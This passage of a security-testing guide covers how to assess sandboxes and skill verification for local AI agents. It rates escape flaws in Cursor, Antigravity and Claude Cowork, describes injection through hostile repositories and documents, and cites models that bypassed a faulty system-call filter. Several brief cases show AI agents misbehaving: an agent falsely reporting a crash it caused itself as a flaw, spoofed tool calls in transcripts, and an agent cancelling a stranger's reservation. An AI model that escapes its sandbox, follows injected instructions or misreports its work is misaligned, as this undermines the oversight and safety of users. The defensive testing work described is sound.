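The step from the unverified level to the declared level looks too large. A single signer's judgement is enough to remove the prompts for declared payments and deletions, and anyone who stole the signer's identity could remove them too. Mistaken declarations are also likely, since Wu and colleagues often found that a skill's description didn't match its behaviour. Metere wants to keep users from approving prompts without reading them. A toolchain could pursue that aim more cautiously by requiring the tested level before it drops the prompt for an irreversible action.

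At the tested level, every change to a set of test files must match an approved action in the log, and every action logged as completed must match a change. Metere checked this rule in 27,000 simulated runs, of which 5,400 had no faults and the rest had one of four kinds of fault. The check caught every fault and raised no false alarms. But the rule catches these four kinds of fault by definition, so the result shows that the implementation follows the rule and is weak evidence about whether a skill that passes is safe. An action would still pass if it wrote harmful text to an approved file, or if it only read data and sent it out through a channel the log doesn't cover.

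In another experiment, ten families of models generated 9,724 requests, about half of them hostile. The basic runtime blocked 76.3% of the hostile requests and no harmless ones. A version with a behavioural monitor blocked 80.2%, with 0.6% false alarms. Metere says the hostile requests that got through were ones the models had failed to make harmful.

#### Formal checks

Metere's first paper presented the formal level only as a goal. The second paper proposes three methods to reach it. The first method analyses a skill's scripts without running them to find every effect they could have. It may overestimate those effects and so reject a harmless script. The second method checks each tool call and refuses any that needs an undeclared capability. The third uses a solver to search sequences of calls, up to a fixed length, for one that breaks the rule about the log.

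Each call in a sequence can use one of the declared capabilities or fall outside them. With 10 capabilities and 8 calls, there are

(10 + 1)^8 = 214,358,881

possible sequences. A ninth call would raise the number to about 2.4 billion. A repair that takes 40 calls is far too long for an exhaustive search, so its safety would depend on the other two methods and the runtime's own log.

The publisher puts the proof in a signed bundle with the skill, and the runtime rechecks the proof at startup, so the user doesn't have to trust whoever produced it. But the proof shows only that the skill stays within its declared capabilities. The text-recognition tool would pass, because it leaked data to a destination it had declared.

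#### Directories and process records

In the directory that Muscariello and colleagues describe, each agent's record has an address computed from its digest, so nobody can alter a record without changing its address. Publishers can choose to add a Sigstore signature. A record can declare features of the agent, such as a label for having passed a safety evaluation. The digest and signature protect the label from changes, but somebody still has to check that the agent passed.

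Kainan and Hershman's records cover the agent's output. In the bug-fix example, the runtime would save a log of each session that contributed to the fix. When the developer committed the change, the runtime would sign an in-toto statement containing the digests of the commit and the logs. It would also list the agent software, the person responsible and, optionally, the models, tools and reviewers. A gate on the delivery platform would block any change that lacked a valid statement. If the fix later proved harmful, the developer could find the session that produced it and see which tool servers the agent had used.

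Both authors work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and delivering packages and could benefit from putting the gate there. The placement is still sensible because a check inside the agent's own software could fail along with the agent.

The signature reveals later changes to the statement but doesn't prevent deletion, and a compromised runtime could sign a false log. Kainan and Hershman cite the independent review of the attack on Hugging Face, which found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A tester can have an agent complete a harmless task, then compare the signed log with process and network records kept outside the machine. If an action appears in those records but not in the log, the log is incomplete, even though its signature is valid.

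## Rating findings and building an assurance case

When a test reaches a canary or gets a tampered skill past the verifier, the owner has to decide how urgent the repair is and whether the agent is safe to use in the meantime. Vendors and researchers often disagree about urgency because they assume different starting points for the attacker.

### What a finding should record

A finding is useful if someone else can repeat the attack, judge how common its starting conditions are, and tell whether a later version still has the flaw. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7574* (2026), an advisory from a security research group, comes close to meeting these criteria. It reports that Claude Desktop checked the disk image of Cowork's virtual machine during the download, but at each later start looked only for the file and a version label beside it, so an altered image would start normally.

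| What to record | Entry in AHA!'s advisory |
|---|---|
| Configuration and versions | Version 1.1617.0 on an ARM Mac, tested on 13 April 2026; flaw confirmed in versions 1.1348.0 to 1.2278.0 |
| Starting access | Code running on the Mac as the ordinary user |
| Boundary crossed | The attacker's code runs inside the virtual machine and survives restarts |
| Outside evidence | A canary file added to the image was readable from a Cowork session |
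| Number of trials | Not given |
| Repair | Check the image's digest or signature before every start |
| Retest | None; AHA! told Anthropic on 3 May and reported no response when it published on 23 June |

The number of trials is missing, but this matters little here because the startup check does the same thing every time. If an attack depends on the model's decisions, the finding should give both the number of attempts and the number of successes. Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend reporting the worst result and the frequency of security-critical failures, since an average can hide both.

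Missing version numbers are a bigger problem. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) reports that the researchers who found SharedRoot, the flaw that exposed a Mac's whole disk to Cowork's virtual machine, did not identify the affected versions of the application, so an owner has to check the guest's kernel and the shared folders directly. Pillar Security's *The hook was already in the workspace* is easier to act on because it names the affected version of Cursor, 2.4.37.

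A tester who uses an agent to search for flaws should reproduce its findings independently. Abdelnabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a faulty test program and reports the resulting crash as a flaw in the software it is testing.

### How the starting point changes the score

Most published severity scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 combines a figure for impact with one for exploitability:

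exploitability = 8.22 × V × C × P × U.

V depends on where the attacker can launch the attack from, C on how complex the attack is, P on the privileges the attacker needs, and U on whether a user has to do something. Each factor is smaller when the attack is harder.

One flaw in Cursor shows how much these assumptions matter. Before version 2.5, an agent could write git hooks that git would later run outside the sandbox. The CVE Program's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) gives the flaw 8.1, assuming high complexity and high privileges. The vulnerability tracker Intruder lists a score of 9.9 for the same flaw, assuming low complexity and low privileges. Both assume the same impact, which works out at about 6.0. The exploitability figures are

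8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.50 × 0.85 = 1.3 and

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 3.1.

The score for an attack that crosses a security boundary is 1.08 times the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The first set of assumptions gives 8.0, slightly below the published 8.1, and the second gives 9.9. Assuming high privileges is hard to defend, because someone who publishes a hostile repository needs no account on the victim's machine.

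The next table applies the same formula to a hypothetical escape that gives full control of the user's files and programs. Attack complexity is low in every row.

| Attacker's starting point | Score if the sandbox counts as a boundary | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a repository that the user opens | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Already runs code on the machine from an ordinary account | 8.8 | 7.8 |
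| Already has administrator rights on the machine | 8.2 | 6.7 |

The middle column is correct for a sandbox escape. How the scorer views the sandbox can change the result as much as the starting point does.

The scores for the kernel flaw behind SharedRoot match the last column. Intruder's *CVE-2026-46331* lists 7.8, for an attacker with local access and low privileges. SOCRadar reports 6.7 from Red Hat and attributes the difference to assumptions about what the attacker needs first. (It also reports 6.7 from Ubuntu, but Ubuntu's *pedit COW kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* gives 7.8.) The assumption of low privileges fits Cowork, where the attack began in an ordinary session. SharedRoot has no CVE identifier of its own, and neither kernel score accounts for the shared disk, which is the most serious part of the problem.

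CVSS 4.0 leaves the same room for judgement. *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists a score of 8.5 for the Cursor flaw involving hook settings. Intruder's *CVE-2026-50549* lists 9.3 for another Cursor flaw. The two ratings have the same impact values and differ only in whether the attack is local and whether the user must act. A hostile repository arrives over the network but causes harm locally, so a scorer could defend classifying the attack as either network or local.

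CVSS scores local attacks lower because the attacker usually has to get onto the machine first. A local agent regularly runs strangers' code, so an attacker often already has this access. Testers should therefore record beside the score exactly where the attacker's code starts running. "Local code execution" could mean inside the sandbox, where a tester should expect hostile code, or on the host, where the attacker needs no escape.

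### How vendors responded

| Report | Vendor's response | Attacker's starting point | Ordinary for a local agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Antigravity escapes | Google accepted them as valid but lowered their severity | Hostile text in a repository | Yes |
| Cursor hook settings | Fix, advisory and CVE | Hostile repository or a file the agent wrote | Yes |
| Codex `git show` | Fix and a high-severity bounty | Agent under hostile influence | Yes |
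| SharedRoot | Anthropic closed the report as informative | Code inside a Cowork session | Yes |
| Cowork on Windows | Anthropic said it was not a security issue | Code already running on the host | No |

#### Google's downgrades

Google considered both Antigravity flaws difficult to exploit, according to the responses that Cohen and colleagues reproduce. It said that exploiting the flaw in the Seatbelt profile would require social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing a prompt injection.

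Google's argument about likelihood has some merit, because the attack has several steps, recent models resist most single injections, and the attack depends on the user's decision to trust the repository. But developers use coding agents to work on other people's repositories, and an attacker can publish many repositories. The sandbox is also meant to contain the injections that succeed. Lowering the severity of an escape because injections are difficult attributes the model's defences to the sandbox.

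Other vendors have treated a hostile repository as an ordinary starting point for an attack. Claude Code had a flaw that let a malicious repository steal data, including API keys, before the user confirmed trust in it. The flaw scored 7.5, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65, as Rashidi reports. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 also accepted contestant-controlled repositories and paid $40,000 for an attack on Codex. Hostile files are an ordinary starting point for attacks on office agents too. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork security risks to watch*, researchers hid instructions in a Word document within 48 hours of Cowork's launch, and the user only had to open the file.

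#### Anthropic's two decisions

Armadin reported its attack on the Windows version of Cowork on 20 March 2026. Anthropic rejected the report four days later because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). That requirement is a good reason not to call the attack an escape. But the attack also removed the virtual machine's network restrictions, so an owner who relies on them to guard against other software on the computer would want the flaw fixed.

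The same reasoning doesn't apply to SharedRoot, which began with code inside a Cowork session. Even if the kernel flaw came from Linux, Anthropic chose to share the Mac's whole disk with the virtual machine. SharedRoot is a security failure when judged against Anthropic's stated goal "to set a hard boundary on what an agent can reach", whatever causes the agent to misbehave.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, so fewer people are exposed, but those who choose to run it locally remain at risk unless they harden the configuration themselves. SOCRadar found no confirmed attacks using SharedRoot, which makes the flaw less alarming, but a tester should still record it as open until a retest on the local version shows otherwise.

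### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a security claim to the evidence for it and states its assumptions. For the laptop in the bug-fix example, the claim might be:

*With the listed versions and settings, an untrusted repository cannot change files outside the project folder while the developer uses the agent for ordinary work.*

The claim covers only changes to files. Reading secrets, sending data and running up a bill need separate claims. The claim also doesn't cover misuse of access that the owner has granted. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes an agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation through a booking system it had permission to use (CoSAI, 2026). Stronger isolation would not have prevented this, because the fault was in what the booking system allowed.

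The argument starts from the fact that only a process can change a file. If that process is inside the sandbox, the sandbox's limits must stop it. If it is on the host, it must not act on the repository's instructions, whether it is the editor, git, a tool server or part of the agent runtime. The software in use must also be the software the tester examined. Monitoring is a backup in case one of these arguments is wrong.

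| Evidence | What it supports | Assumption left open |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration review | The intended limits apply to every sandboxed process | The policy protects the right files |
| Escape tests | Code inside the sandbox cannot change a canary outside it | An attacker won't find a flaw the tester missed |
| Tests of host programs | Programs outside the sandbox don't act on hostile project files | The tester found every relevant program and event |
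| Artefact verification | The agent, sandbox and tools match approved copies | The signers are trustworthy, and nothing changes after the check |
| Monitoring | Someone learns about a forbidden change | The monitor sees the change, and someone acts on the alert |

The first assumption is easy to overlook. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the surveyed papers assumed an honest policy author and did not address mistakes in the policy. If the policy accidentally permits writes to the whole home folder, the claim will be false even if the sandbox enforces the policy perfectly.

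The reports above include evidence against the claim. SharedRoot contradicts the second row because code in the sandbox could change files across the Mac. The Cursor and Antigravity flaws involving project settings contradict the third. Any one of these flaws makes the claim false for the affected installation, even if the results in the other rows are good.

Armadin's attack doesn't contradict this claim, because it starts with access that already lets an attacker change the user's files. The disk image flaw starts with the same access, so a repository alone can't exploit it. The flaw does undermine the fourth row, because the image that starts may differ from the one Claude Desktop checked during the download. A precise claim therefore makes it easier to settle whether a disputed report matters to a particular owner.

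Monitoring provides a different kind of support because it may detect a change only after the damage is done. According to SOCRadar, Anthropic says that security software on the host can't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The monitor should therefore watch the host's own files for changes outside the attached folders. Someone must also respond to the alerts. OpenAI received alerts about its package proxy before the attack on Hugging Face but let the evaluations continue.

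If the tester finds that the editor runs a task file written by the agent, the owner can change the editor's settings and repeat the test. The owner could instead require developers to open such projects only inside a virtual machine, and narrow the claim to that setup. The assurance case should also state how much testing supports each row. For any series of runs without an escape, it should give the upper bound those runs place on the model's escape rate.

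### What makes the evidence stale

| Change | Evidence that becomes stale | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Injection rates and escape attempts that a model chose | Trials that depend on the model's decisions |
| Larger token budget | Failed escape searches and tests of the spending limit | Searches at the new budget, and the limit itself |
| New tool or tool server | The inventory, and tests of network routes and host programs | Every test that involves something the tool can reach |
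| Host update | Configuration review, escape tests and file-handling tests | Checks on the updated kernel, hypervisor, editor or git |
| Changed signing policy | Tests of the verifier | Valid, unsigned, outdated and wrongly signed artefacts |

A new model can make a test result look better or worse without any change to the sandbox. CoSAI describes a test of nine frontier models in a sandbox with a faulty system-call filter. Some found they could bypass the filter by using an alternative numbering of system calls. Newer generations tried more of the standard attacks but didn't find this one. If the owner had switched to a newer model and retested only by having it search for weaknesses, the results would have improved while the fault remained. A direct check of the filter gives the same result whichever model the agent uses.

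Evidence can also become outdated even when nothing on the laptop has changed. According to Ubuntu, the kernel flaw behind SharedRoot received its CVE identifier on 16 June 2026 and became widely known as a way to gain administrator rights on 26 June. A version comparison run on 15 June could not have flagged that identifier. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that security tests lose value as researchers disclose and patch new flaws. They note that some intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s became obsolete within two years but remained in use for over a decade.

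The assurance case should have an expiry date and a list of changes that require a retest. For a laptop that runs unfamiliar repositories every day, a monthly version comparison and an annual human test would be a reasonable start. The owner should bring both forward when a relevant flaw becomes public.

### Automated checks and human tests

Software can repeat any check that has a fixed expected result. On every release, it can:

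- compare the running sandbox's settings and versions with the approved list;
- try to write to outside canaries with each tool the agent can use;
- try forbidden network connections, with a permitted one as a control;
- offer the verifier one valid skill and the faulty versions;
- trigger each resource limit on a disposable machine;
- repeat the test for every flaw that the vendor has fixed.

Some searches for new flaws can also be automated. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a tool in which a language model proposes ways around a command denylist and a sandbox checks whether they work. It tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A developer could run such a tool whenever the denylist changes, but finding no bypass would still be weak evidence that the list is complete.

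A human tester is more useful where nobody yet knows what result to expect. Someone has to decide which files need protection, find out which host programs read them, and judge whether an approval prompt would make sense to a user. People are also better able to notice when two choices that each look acceptable combine badly, as the shared disk and the kernel's features did in SharedRoot. A model can help with that search, but a person should confirm the finding and decide whether it starts from ordinary conditions. Every confirmed finding can then become an automated check.

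### What official guidance asks for

Much of the published guidance on agent security is advice, even when it uses words such as "must".

| Body | Status of its guidance | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, with two other US agencies | Voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents | Shutdown policies for unintended activity and failed controls |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Interim advice, with formal guidance to follow | Levels of isolation to match the risk |
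| OWASP, a software-security organisation | A list of common risks in applications that use language models | Names unbounded resource use and excessive agency as risks |
| CoSAI | Industry recommendations | Checks before each run, patching, alerts and logs |

The OWASP list is a useful reminder to test spending limits and permissions, but it can't show that either works. The NIST practices are for organisations that run large evaluations, so a laptop owner would have to adapt them. An employer or customer can make any of this advice a requirement by putting it in a policy or contract, and the tester should record such requirements separately from recommendations.

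CoSAI's recommendations are the closest to this test plan. CoSAI advises checking before every agent run that forbidden network connections fail, that file boundaries hold, and that the system-call filter blocks calls using the alternative numbering. This would catch a sandbox that has silently stopped working since the last release test. The checks need to be quick, so the slower escape and resource tests can run at each new release instead.

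CoSAI recommends having no known exploitable flaws in any component that enforces isolation, measuring how quickly patches arrive, and naming a temporary protection when a patch has to wait. It considers it unrealistic to promise software with no known vulnerabilities. The three recommendations are easier to verify than a general statement that the product is up to date.

It also recommends alerts for blocked connections, repeated policy violations and attempts to change the sandbox's settings. The logs should be outside the agent's reach, with each entry cryptographically linked to the one before it so that a reader can detect alterations. These logs support the monitoring row of the assurance case. The tester can check them by making a harmless but forbidden request, confirming that an alert arrives, and then altering a copy of the log to see whether the verifier detects the change.
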